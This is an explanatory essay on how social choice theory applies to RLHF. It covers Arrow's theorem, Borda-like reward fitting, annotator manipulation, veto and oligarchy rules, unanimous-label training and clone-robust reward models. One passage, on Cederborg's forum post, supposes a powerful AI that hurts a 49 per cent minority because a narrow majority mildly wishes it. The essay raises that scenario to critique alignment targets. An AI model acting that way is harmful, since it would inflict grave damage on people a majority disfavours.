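Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare elections with RLHF. In standard social choice theory, each voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. In RLHF, the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not represent the public. An election also ends with a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on predicting scores for new responses and neglected how to combine conflicting judgements.

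They warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input is untenable, because the conditions that matter depend on the decision. Some conditions have no obvious counterpart in RLHF, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie for first place. Others have to be rewritten to fit RLHF. For example, their version of unanimity covers responses and people absent from the training data, and it applies only when everyone prefers one response to another by more than some margin.

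Dai and Fleisig's rewritten Condorcet condition is less convincing. In an election, X beats Y if more people prefer X. In their definition, X beats Y if the average difference in reward across the population favours X by more than the margin. If two annotators prefer X by 1 point each and a third prefers Y by 3 points, X wins by majority but Y wins on average. Averages can never form a cycle, so the new definition avoids Condorcet's paradox, but only by assuming that a point means the same for every annotator. Arrow left strength of preference out of his framework because he thought comparing it between people was meaningless.

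Another difference is that a model has to produce good responses and doesn't need to rank the bad ones carefully, so a cycle below a shared favourite does little harm. The lower rankings still matter somewhat, because at any finite tilt strength the policy's probabilities depend on every score, and early in training the policy may be choosing mostly between mediocre responses.

Labels could also contain more than an order. Suppose the annotators grade each driving response on its own, and the developer ranks the responses by their median grade:

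| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| B | Good | Excellent | Terrible | Good |
| C | Terrible | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Each annotator's grades match their original ranking, but B has the highest median grade, followed by C and then A. With an odd number of annotators, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting.

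The method relies on annotators using the words in the same way. If annotator 3 is a more generous marker and calls C excellent, A good and B poor, their ranking is unchanged but all three medians become "good", and the objective is indecisive. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely enough, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem returns. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest that even one person's thresholds can move. Standard comparison data avoid this difficulty by recording only which response won, which also discards whatever the grades could have added. (Numerical measures of satisfaction raise the same issue of comparing people, along with others that belong with the choice of an aggregation rule.)

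### Annotators who misreport their preferences

So far every annotator has labelled honestly, but one who cares about the finished model might do better by lying. Fitted reward scores tend to follow the Borda count, which, with four responses, gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. Suppose annotator 1 ranks the responses W, X, Y, Z, and two others rank them X, W, Y, Z. X wins by 11 points to W's 10. If annotator 1 falsely puts X last, X drops to 9 points and W wins.

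Annotator 1 placed W above X in both rankings, so nobody's order of W and X changed, but the pooled order did. This violates independence. The best argument for the condition is that a rule satisfying it would be immune to this manipulation. Borda is said to have answered the objection by saying that he intended his scheme for honest people.

Changing the voting rule won't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from every possible set of reported rankings, and at least three options can win, then it either has a dictator or sometimes gives somebody a reason to misreport. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, meaning it never gives anyone such a reason, but an annotator's comparisons in RLHF feed into the scores of many responses at once.

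A policy can choose among responses at random instead of always giving a single winner, but this helps only a little. Gibbard proved in 1978 that a strategyproof random rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed options. For example, the rule could pick a random annotator each time and give that person's favourite response. Annotators can't gain by lying about their preferences under this rule, but the model never offers a compromise that is everybody's second choice.

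Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what this means for training. In their model, each annotator attaches a weight to each feature of a response, and the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction. One of their examples has two features, here called detail and caution. Response P scores ½ on both, while Q scores ¾ on detail and 0 on caution. One annotator values only detail and the other values only caution. Total satisfaction is 1 with P and ¾ with Q, so the model learns to give P if both annotators label honestly. But if the annotator who values detail labels as though they disliked caution as much as they liked detail, the reported totals become ½ for P and ¾ for Q, and the model learns to give Q. This raises the dishonest annotator's satisfaction from ½ to ¾ and lowers the other's from ½ to 0.

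Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case a single dishonest annotator can make an existing method for combining annotators' rewards almost arbitrarily bad. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its random version, they also prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method (one where nobody gains by lying) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. For example, suppose there are 40 annotators, about as many as InstructGPT had. Each has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and one further response is worth 0.9 to everybody. The shared response gives an average satisfaction of 0.9, while picking a random annotator's favourite, which is strategyproof, gives 0.025.

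This bound describes the worst case. If all 40 annotators had the same favourite, the random rule would lose nothing. The proof also assumes a method that handles any preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by narrowing the problem. They assume the policy can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even under pessimistic estimates. Exaggerating has little effect on a median, because an annotator who already wants more detail doesn't move it by claiming to want far more. The remaining gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, provided these cover the possible policies well.

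The paper also claims that, with enough annotators and data, the method converges on the policy with the highest average satisfaction. This claim looks too strong, because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average as annotators are added. If 60 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many people take part. The method would then favour a majority with a mild preference over a minority with a much stronger one. The method also requires the developer to know who supplied each label, which the standard training record omits.

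Dai and Fleisig consider strategic annotators a less pressing problem in RLHF than strategic voters are in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the output is a set of scores. They cite work on classifiers in which about 10 per cent of the people supplying data had to coordinate before they substantially affected the result. An annotator would also need to know roughly what the others prefer and how the training will combine the labels. Paid contractors with little stake in the model probably don't bother. The risk seems greater when a developer invites the public to settle a political question, because organised groups would have a reason to take part and could agree on what to say.

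### What a developer has to give up

If the labels contain only rankings, Arrow's theorem leaves a developer to decide which condition to break.

Developers can stop claiming that their method handles any set of opinions. Majority voting works whenever the majority's preferences contain no cycle, and some questions rule out cycles, for example those on which people's preferences are single-peaked. The developer then needs evidence that the annotators' preferences have this structure, and a plan for the prompts where they don't.

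Almost all familiar ranked voting methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and so does a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. The order of two responses then depends partly on which other responses the annotators judged, and annotators can exploit this.

Unanimity is harder to abandon, though a developer does so whenever they fix part of the ranking in advance. For example, a company might rank a refusal above instructions for making a weapon even if every annotator disagrees. Few people would object to that choice, but if the company fixed the whole ranking in advance, the annotators' preferences would have no effect.

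Giving up equal say is simple and fairly common. A developer can treat its own written standard as authoritative and hire annotators to apply it, much as OpenAI chose contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. The result can be coherent, but the company can't claim that it aggregated everyone's preferences. A rule can also be unfair without having a dictator. Mishra observes that a rule giving all the power to two annotators would satisfy Arrow's non-dictatorship condition and still be undemocratic.

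The remaining condition a developer could relax is consistency. They could accept cycles, but no set of scores can represent a cycle. A milder option keeps strict preferences consistent but lets X tie with Y and Y tie with Z even though X ranks above Z. Gibbard showed in 1969 that, with the other conditions in place, this leads to an oligarchy, in which every member of some group of annotators has a veto.

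## Why giving every annotator a veto leads to indecision

A developer who wants to satisfy everyone could take the aim literally and rank one response above another only if nobody objects. This rule gives every annotator a veto over every pair. The pooled preference also has no cycles as long as each annotator's own preferences are consistent, because if everyone ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then everyone ranks X above Z.

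In the driving example, however, the veto rule produces no rankings at all, whereas majority voting produced three that formed a cycle. Annotator 2 objects to putting the recommendation (A) above the list of considerations (B), annotator 3 objects to putting B above the referral (C), and annotator 1 objects to putting C above A. For each pair, the other two annotators object to the opposite order.

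The rule fails only one of Arrow's conditions, the requirement of a full and consistent ranking. This is harmless when everyone has the same favourite, as with the response that asks about the father's eyesight, but vetoes cause trouble when people disagree about which response is best.

### Ties and unranked pairs

When annotators disagree about a pair, a veto rule can declare the two responses tied or leave them unranked. The Pareto extension rule, which Amartya Sen studied, declares a tie. The strong Pareto rule leaves the pair unranked. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare the two rules using a set of rankings that we can apply to the driving responses:

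| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

Everyone prefers A to C, so both rules put A above C. The annotators disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so the Pareto extension rule ties A with B and B with C. No reward model can represent all of this, because the ties require r(A) = r(B) = r(C) and the unanimous preference requires r(A) > r(C). The objective is incoherent even though neither the individual nor the majority preferences form a cycle.

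Under the strong Pareto rule, the only requirement is r(A) > r(C). Scores that meet it are easy to find, but they can place B above A, below C or anywhere between them. The annotators' preferences don't determine B's position, so it depends on something else in the training process.

For the original driving rankings, the Pareto extension rule ties all three responses, so their scores are equal and the optimal policy is the reference policy. The strong Pareto rule, however, allows any scores.

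When a group disagrees about A and B, it seems more accurate to call them unranked than tied. Suppose the developer corrects a spelling mistake in A, and everyone prefers the corrected version. If the group had found A and B equally good, the corrected A should now beat B, but annotator 2 still prefers B and objects. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In *Arrovian Juntas*, Eisermann (2018) similarly distinguishes a tie, where two options are judged equally good, from incomparability, where the comparison is left undecided. A reward model can't record that distinction, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

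### Why equal treatment gives everyone a veto

Allowing ties is not enough to avoid giving everybody a veto. Allan Gibbard showed this in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, which he wrote in the 1969–70 academic year and published in 2014. He kept Arrow's other conditions and required the rule to compare every pair, but he let ties behave as they do in the table above, where A ties with B and B ties with C while A ranks above C. In 1984 the economist John Weymark proved a companion theorem for rules that must be fully transitive but can leave pairs unranked.

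In both cases some group of annotators forms an oligarchy. If all its members prefer X to Y, X ranks above Y whatever anyone else wants. If even one member prefers Y, X can't rank above Y. The theorems differ in what happens when members disagree:

| What the pooled preference must be | Who controls it | Result when members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with consistent strict preferences but possibly inconsistent ties | An oligarchy | A tie |
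| Fully transitive, but possibly incomplete | An oligarchy | An unranked pair |
| Complete and fully transitive (Arrow's condition) | A dictator | Cannot arise |

The proof begins like Arrow's, with decisive groups, whose members can force a result on any pair by agreeing. Arrow's method of splitting such a group into ever smaller ones no longer works, because it needs two assumptions. The first is that if A doesn't rank above C, then C ranks at least as high as A. The second is that if B ranks above C and C ranks at least as high as A, then B ranks above A. Weymark's version drops the first assumption and Gibbard's drops the second.

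Any two decisive groups must still overlap, and the overlap is itself decisive. Suppose annotators 1 and 3 in the original driving example form one decisive group, and annotators 1 and 2 form another. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. Annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B ranks above C. A must then rank above C, which only annotator 1 wants. Annotator 1 has therefore decided how A and C rank against everyone else's wishes, and the argument in Arrow's proof that extends this power from one pair to all the others still applies.

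If we keep taking overlaps, we reach the smallest decisive group, which every other decisive group contains. This group, the oligarchy, can't be empty, because the rule would then have overruled a unanimous preference. Each of its members has a veto. If nobody reports ties and X ranks above Y despite one member's objection, the people who prefer X have won without that member. They are then a decisive group, which is impossible because every decisive group contains the whole oligarchy.

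If all annotators count equally, so that swapping two people's labels never changes the result, the oligarchy cannot include some annotators and exclude others. It must include everyone, so a single objection can block a ranking. Eisermann's classification of these rules includes more elaborate arrangements, such as one where a third annotator gains a say only when the first is indifferent, but these treat annotators unequally.

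Gibbard thought oligarchies of any size were a poor way to govern, because a small one is undemocratic and one that includes everybody is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins).

Duddy and Piggins try to avoid this problem by letting a preference hold to a degree. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which X ranks above Y is the share of people who prefer X. One dissenter in a hundred lowers it only from 1 to 0.99, which is a much weaker veto. Whether this works depends on how we define consistency for degrees, and under a stricter definition every member of the oligarchy regains a full veto. The proportional rule also doesn't help a developer who needs scores, because in the driving example it reproduces the original cycle: A above B, B above C and C above A, each to degree two thirds.

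### How quickly unanimity disappears

A veto rule is only useful if annotators agree on enough pairs. Suppose m annotators judge a pair independently, and each has a probability p of siding with the more popular response. The chance that they are unanimous is

p^m + (1 − p)^m

If preferences are random, p is one half and the formula becomes 2 × (1/2)^m. For ten annotators that is 1/512.

| Annotators | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
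|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | Practically 0 | 0.5% | 61% |

If ten people ranked nine responses at random, they would all agree on an average of only 0.07 of the 36 pairs, so most prompts would produce no agreed rankings. Even if 90 per cent of a population preferred the same response in each pair, 50 people drawn from it would be unanimous on only about one pair in 200.

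Mistakes make this worse. If 50 annotators all prefer X, but each label has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the labels will be unanimous only 36 per cent of the time. Recruiting more annotators usually makes a majority verdict more reliable, but under a veto rule each new annotator adds another chance of an accidental objection. Asking the same annotators to repeat their judgements would help more than recruiting new ones.

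Real pairs vary in difficulty, which makes unanimity more common than the average rate of agreement suggests. Suppose p is 99 per cent for half the pairs and 81 per cent for the rest. The average is still 90 per cent, but all 50 annotators would agree on about 30 per cent of pairs, not 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of these would be easy pairs, so the veto rule would still leave almost all the contested ones undecided.

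Tolerating a few objections lets annotators settle many more comparisons. Suppose 40 annotators each side with the popular response 90 per cent of the time. They will be unanimous on 1.5 per cent of pairs, but at least 36 of them will agree on about 63 per cent. Requiring 36 of the 40 to agree also prevents cycles among up to nine responses. Each step of a nine-step cycle would have at most four objectors, making at most 36 objections in total, so at least one annotator would have to accept every step, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking.

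This threshold rule treats everyone equally and gives nobody a veto. It avoids the oligarchy theorems by giving up transitivity. If 90 per cent prefer A to B and 90 per cent prefer B to C, only 80 per cent are certain to prefer A to C, so the rule may leave A and C unranked. Scores can still be consistent with every ranking the rule makes, because those rankings contain no cycle. The rule looks like a better compromise than unanimity, although it can overrule a minority of up to 10 per cent.

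### What one objection does to safety labels

Developers are most likely to want a veto in safety labelling, because one person may notice a danger that everyone else missed. Small panels agree fairly often. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose among allowing, warning, sending for review and refusing, and agreed on 85.5 per cent of 27,819 labels. Almost two thirds of those agreements were on "allow". *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports that three evaluators agreed fully on 726 of 1,000 items, with "uncertain" as one of the possible labels. On another 87 items, two evaluators chose "safe" and one chose "unsafe". If a single "unsafe" vote decided the label, it would overturn the majority on all 87.

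A larger panel is more likely to include someone who objects. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. In one part of the data, 104 American raters judged each of 350 conversations, not counting 19 raters whom the researchers removed for low-quality work. Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

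Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, on subjects such as harmful advice, bias and misinformation, and the researchers counted a single "yes" as a rating of "unsafe". If one rater's "unsafe" were also enough to fail the conversation, every conversation would have 1,664 chances to fail.

We can work out the minimum share of conversations that would be labelled unsafe if one rater's objection were enough. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same conversations and found that the majority of raters called 24 per cent of them unsafe. Even if every rater had objected to all of these, they would account for only 24 of the 33 percentage points of unsafe ratings. The other 9 points must come from conversations where no more than half the raters objected, so at least 18 per cent of all conversations drew objections from some raters but not a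 majority. The rule would therefore label at least 42 per cent of the conversations unsafe.

The true figure is probably much higher, because this minimum applies only if the objections are concentrated in as few conversations as possible. A conversation would have an even chance of passing all 104 raters only if each rater had less than about a 1-in-150 chance of objecting to it.

A stricter rule would sometimes come closer to expert opinion. Trust and safety experts called half of the conversations unsafe and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent, nearly always because the experts were stricter. When a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", the chatbot replied that it might not be the best person to ask. The experts called this conversation unsafe because of bias, while 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. But the experts also objected to a cheerful exchange about Fourth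 of July fireworks because fireworks are regulated goods, so agreement with the experts does not prove that a conversation was dangerous.

Who sits on the panel also matters. When a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded enthusiastically, 71 per cent of Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 44 per cent of White raters. A majority vote among the White raters would not have flagged it. This is a good reason to take a minority's objection seriously, but it doesn't require giving every rater a veto. A developer could flag a conversation whenever a substantial share of any group objects.

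### Training on unanimous labels

Unanimous labels also matter in a method that gives nobody a veto. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide users into types, each with its own reward function. They seek the policy that maximises the average reward across types, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. Under this objective, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh the majority, and any type can be outweighed.

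They prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 99 per cent of users are indifferent between X and Y, and 1 per cent prefer Y by 100 points. Y has an average advantage of 1 point but wins only about 50.5 per cent of comparisons. If the group that prefers Y were ten times smaller and its preference ten times stronger, the average advantage would be the same, but Y would win only 50.05 per cent. As the group shrinks further and its preference grows in proportion, the labels approach coin flips. They would also approach coin flips if the small group preferred X, so no fixed amount of data is enough to distinguish the two populations in every case.

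The developer therefore needs to know something about who supplied each label. Shirali and colleagues consider the most generous case, in which one user of every type labels every pair. Let d be the reward difference in favour of X for a given type. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a user of this type chooses X are e^d. If K types choose independently, multiplying their odds gives

P(all choose X) / P(all choose Y) = e^(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) = e^(K × average difference)

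The developer can therefore work out the average reward difference from the unanimous labels. Suppose again that two types prefer X by 1 point each and a third prefers Y by 3 points, so Y wins on average. All three agree on X about 2.5 per cent of the time and on Y about 6.9 per cent of the time, so Y gets 73 per cent of the unanimous labels. The developer learns that Y is better on average but discards more than 90 per cent of the data.

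Shirali and colleagues turn this into a version of DPO. The loss for a unanimous pair is −log σ(K × h), where h is the reward difference that the policy implies in favour of the chosen response. A pair with any disagreement adds nothing to the loss. This loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it leads to the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty.

The paper's main theorem shows that no consistent loss of this kind can use disagreements, even though throwing them all away seems wasteful. The theorem applies to direct methods such as DPO when there are more than three equally common annotator types, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss depends on a pair of responses only through the policy and the reference policy.

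The proof looks at how the loss changes as the policy shifts towards one response. At the correct policy, these changes must average out to zero over all the ways the types might vote. Now imagine that every type except two is almost certain of its choice, and that those certain types already disagree. Only four voting patterns remain likely, and all of them contain disagreement. By making one type uncertain at a time, the researchers work out how the four changes relate to each other. The average then comes to

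g × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

where g is the change for one of the patterns, and p and q are the probabilities that the two uncertain types choose a particular response. This must be zero for every p and q, so g must be zero. A loss may assign some number to a disagreement, but the number can't depend on the policy, so it has no effect on training.

When people's preferences conflict, a unanimous vote requires some of them to choose the response they like less. In the example with three types, two types must do this for the vote for Y to be unanimous. The method relies on people doing this less often the stronger their preference is. If the three annotators in the driving example always chose the response they preferred, they would never agree on a pair, and the method would have no data.

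The experiments show that the loss can work when unanimous labels are available. Shirali and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on conversations that they relabelled with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They then measured how often each method ranked a pair in the same order as the average reward:

| Method | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels |
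|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Direct training of the policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels improved the results in all five runs of each method, though the gain in direct training ranged from 1 to almost 9 percentage points. But the researchers created these labels by resampling the simulated users' choices on each pair until all three agreed. No pair was lost, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of discarding pairs on which real annotators disagree. The experiment also used three user types, and the theorem requires at least four.

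A developer still has other options under the theorem. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type and relabelling the data with their average score. This uses every label and remains consistent, but the developer must train and store several models. They also propose a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of labels from the same person, but it only approximates the best policy. Disagreement therefore makes direct training harder, but the average reward can still rank the responses.

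### The case for a veto and the problem of the default

The strongest reason to give everyone a veto is that a majority could otherwise harm a minority. In the forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that acts on the wishes of billions of people and always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose 51 per cent of them agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The AI would do it, because that outcome beats every other by 51 to 49. In ordinary politics, courts, divided powers or the risk of civil war would deter a narrow majority with such a weak preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove these deterrents.

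The example is extreme, and it concerns an AI that can reshape people's lives rather than a chatbot choosing between two answers. A reward model fitted directly to a 51-to-49 split would also give the two responses nearly equal scores. But the argument shows that a majority rule can be coherent and still cause terrible harm to a minority.

Cederborg considers giving minorities bargaining power by having people's representatives negotiate as if a randomly chosen vote might settle the outcome. A majority would then have to make concessions in case it lost. But the largest concessions would go to whoever threatened the most harm. Someone who wanted everyone else to suffer could demand a great deal in return for giving up that wish.

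A veto would block such threats if the AI could take only actions that left nobody worse off. Cederborg rejects this as well, because in a large enough group every possible action, "including inaction", makes somebody worse off. The AI would then have no acceptable option, since even doing nothing when people disagree means choosing an outcome that somebody objected to.

A veto rule therefore needs a default response, and the default can determine the outcome. Suppose the driving model gives response A unless all three annotators prefer a change. Annotators 2 and 3 would both rather have C, but A is annotator 1's favourite, so annotator 1 blocks the change. Likewise, annotator 2 would block any change from B, and annotator 3 would block any change from C, so whoever chooses the default also chooses which annotator gets their favourite response. With 100 annotators, one person who prefers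 the default could block a change that the other 99 want.

In preference training, the default is often the reference policy, whose habits come from its earlier training. If it is left unchanged, annotators who happen to like those habits get what they want without persuading anyone, so keeping the default is less neutral than it may look.

"Unsafe if anyone says so" avoids indecision because it explicitly defaults to treating the conversation as unsafe. This makes sense when wrongly blocking a response does little harm and wrongly permitting one could do serious harm. It makes less sense for questions about medicine or the law, where refusing can also hurt people. The argument for a veto therefore depends on one kind of mistake being worse than the other, and a developer could account for that directly by requiring, say, 80 per cent of raters to call a response safe.

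Cederborg prefers a narrower protection that gives each person meaningful influence over the AI's goals for that person. This resembles Sen's minimal liberalism and is more practical than a veto over everything, because most decisions would concern only some people. Sen's paradox still applies, though, if each person's say is final and people care about how the AI treats others.

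## What a single reward score does with disagreement

Fitting a reward model applies a voting rule, even though developers rarely choose one. An ideal case shows which rule it is. Suppose there is one prompt with a fixed set of responses, annotators have compared every pair equally often and an unlimited number of times, and each response can receive any score regardless of the others' scores. (Real reward models score responses through shared features, which causes further problems.) Any problem in this ideal case must come from combining many people's preferences into one score.

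### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

L(r) = − Σ P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

summed over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. Differentiating with respect to r(y) and setting the result to zero gives

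Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z)

where both sums run over every response z other than y. The left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict for y, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. The fit can therefore get individual pairs wrong, as long as each response's total comes out right. Dividing the right side by the number of opponents gives y's Borda score, the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the responses it could face.

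The fitted scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Suppose X has a higher fitted score than Y. Then X has a higher predicted win rate than Y against every third response, and a predicted win rate above one half against Y. Its predicted total is higher, so its actual total must be higher too. If the fitted scores are equal, so are the totals. When one response wins every comparison, no finite score fits the data, but developers can add a small penalty on large scores, and the ranking still matches the Borda ranking.

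Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Ford did so independently in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. They all assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that assumption the result is unsurprising, because a better response wins more often against any alternative. The result matters more when choices don't follow the formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2023, with annotators whose preferences conflict. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers meant it to.

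A Borda score is roughly the average percentile that a response reaches in the annotators' own rankings. An annotator can't move a response beyond first or last place, however much they love it or however seriously it would harm them. This is how the assistant in the college-admissions example learns to mention the Pell Grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted order usually matches the order of average satisfaction if the hidden context only adds random variation to each response's value, independently and in the same way for every response. Groups with opposed interests don't meet this condition, because their disagreements are concentrated on particular responses.

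### How a cycle becomes a tie

In the driving example, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons against one rival and one third against the other. All three Borda scores are one half, so the reward model gives the recommendation (A), the list of considerations (B) and the referral (C) the same score. Equal scores make the reference policy optimal, so fitting the incoherent pooled preference has produced an indecisive objective.

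Equal scores predict a 50 per cent chance for every comparison, when the true figure is two thirds for one side. The average cost of this error is

⅔ × log(⅔ ÷ ½) + ⅓ × log(⅓ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.057

per comparison, measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The loss is 0.693, while perfect predictions would bring it down to 0.637. A developer who looked only at the loss and the scores couldn't tell this cycle from a prompt on which the annotators had tossed coins, because coin tosses also give equal scores and a loss of 0.693. The separate counts for each pair would reveal the difference.

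The scores tie exactly only when the cycle is perfectly balanced. If 34 per cent of annotators hold annotator 1's ranking and 33 per cent hold each of the others, A's score exceeds C's by about 0.03. With a few hundred comparisons per pair, chance could easily reverse a gap this small, yet tilting the model strongly toward high scores can turn the gap into a visible habit.

Less balanced cycles can give a clear ranking. In the population that Mishra described, with 30, 45 and 25 per cent holding the rankings of annotators 1, 2 and 3, the Borda scores are 0.43 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.48 for C. The reward model ranks B first even though 55 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. It overrules the narrowest of the three majorities and keeps the two large ones, which seems a sensible way to break a cycle.

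### How a third response reverses the first two

Fitting can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the driving responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher. Now add C:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
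| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

B now has the highest score, about 0.31 above A. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, although 60 per cent still prefer A to B. The scores rank B above A even though no annotator changed their mind about either response, which violates Arrow's independence condition. A is also the Condorcet winner and the favourite of three annotators out of five, yet it does not get the highest score.

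The reversal happens because A and B are both compared with C. B always beats C, while A beats it only 60 per cent of the time. If all the disagreement were noise around one true ranking, this would be useful evidence that B is better than A, just as results against a common opponent help to rate two chess players. When preferences conflict, this evidence isn't useful, because it outweighs the direct comparison between A and B, which shows which response more people prefer.

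Choosing B is reasonable in one respect: no annotator ranks it last, whereas two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and mention the common complaint that it rewards blandness. For a question about an elderly parent's driving, some people may well want the broadly acceptable answer.

But B leads because of where C falls in the annotators' rankings. If the third response had been gibberish that everyone ranked last, A would have kept its lead, with a Borda score of 0.8 to B's 0.7. The responses in the data are whatever an earlier model produced, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much weight a minority's objection deserves.

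The Borda winner also doesn't always give people the most satisfaction on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Sixty per cent of annotators value the first at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value the second at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first response beats both of the others by majority, and its average value is 6, against 2.8 and 2. Yet its Borda score is 0.57, against 0.60 for the second (counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win).

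### Near-duplicate responses

The added response can be a rewording of an existing one. Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, and each wording counts as a separate response in the comparison data.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example that maps directly onto the driving question. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators hold annotator 1's ranking and 30 per cent hold each of the other two. Their choices are slightly noisy: each annotator picks a response over the one ranked just below it 91 per cent of the time. Adding an exact copy of the referral changes the Borda scores as follows:

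| Data | A (recommendation) | B (considerations) | C (referral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three responses | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With a copy of C | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Adding a second referral changes the top response from A to B, because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons with the referral and A wins only 45 per cent. Anyone able to add responses to the data could change the outcome this way without altering any labels.

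Voting theorists call a rule "independent of clones" if copying a candidate can't change who wins. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this requirement to reward models. A response that is close enough to an existing one should receive nearly the same score, and adding it should barely change the earlier scores. The standard way of fitting reward models doesn't meet this requirement. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder because there is no obvious point at which two answers become different.

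Their solution gives each response a weight and minimises

− Σ w(y) × w(z) × P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(y) × r(y)²

where the second term is the penalty on large scores and λ sets its strength. To find the weights, the developer represents each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. A response's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response.

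For example, three responses might sit at three corners of a square. The two at opposite corners have weights of 0.375 each, and the one between them has 0.25. If we add a near-copy of one of the opposite-corner responses, a tenth of a side away along an edge, the copy and the original have weights of about 0.395 and 0.025, a total of 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. As the copy moves closer to the original, their combined weight approaches 0.375, the weight the original had alone, so the pair counts as a single response.

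The weighted scores rank responses by their weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies if similar responses have similar value to each annotator. But the method doesn't restore Arrow's independence condition. In the five-annotator example, C differs enough from A and B to keep a substantial weight, so it can still reverse their order.

The researchers also tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions about food, art or romance, then play three types of annotator whose tastes formed a cycle. With 1,000 comparisons, standard fitting scored romance highest. In a second data set, they added descriptions about restaurants, which were nearly the same as the food descriptions. Standard fitting then scored art highest, while the weighted scores hardly changed.

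This shows that the problem can occur with real text, but the researchers chose the tastes and topics to produce it, and they say the test doesn't show how common it is. The weights also depend on the embedding and on what counts as the whole space. In the main test, the researchers used a unit cube with one dimension for each number in the embedding, and much of that cube presumably corresponds to no sensible text. They report similar results for other choices. Procaccia and colleagues also mention that Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed a different set of weights, so a developer could measure crowding in another way.

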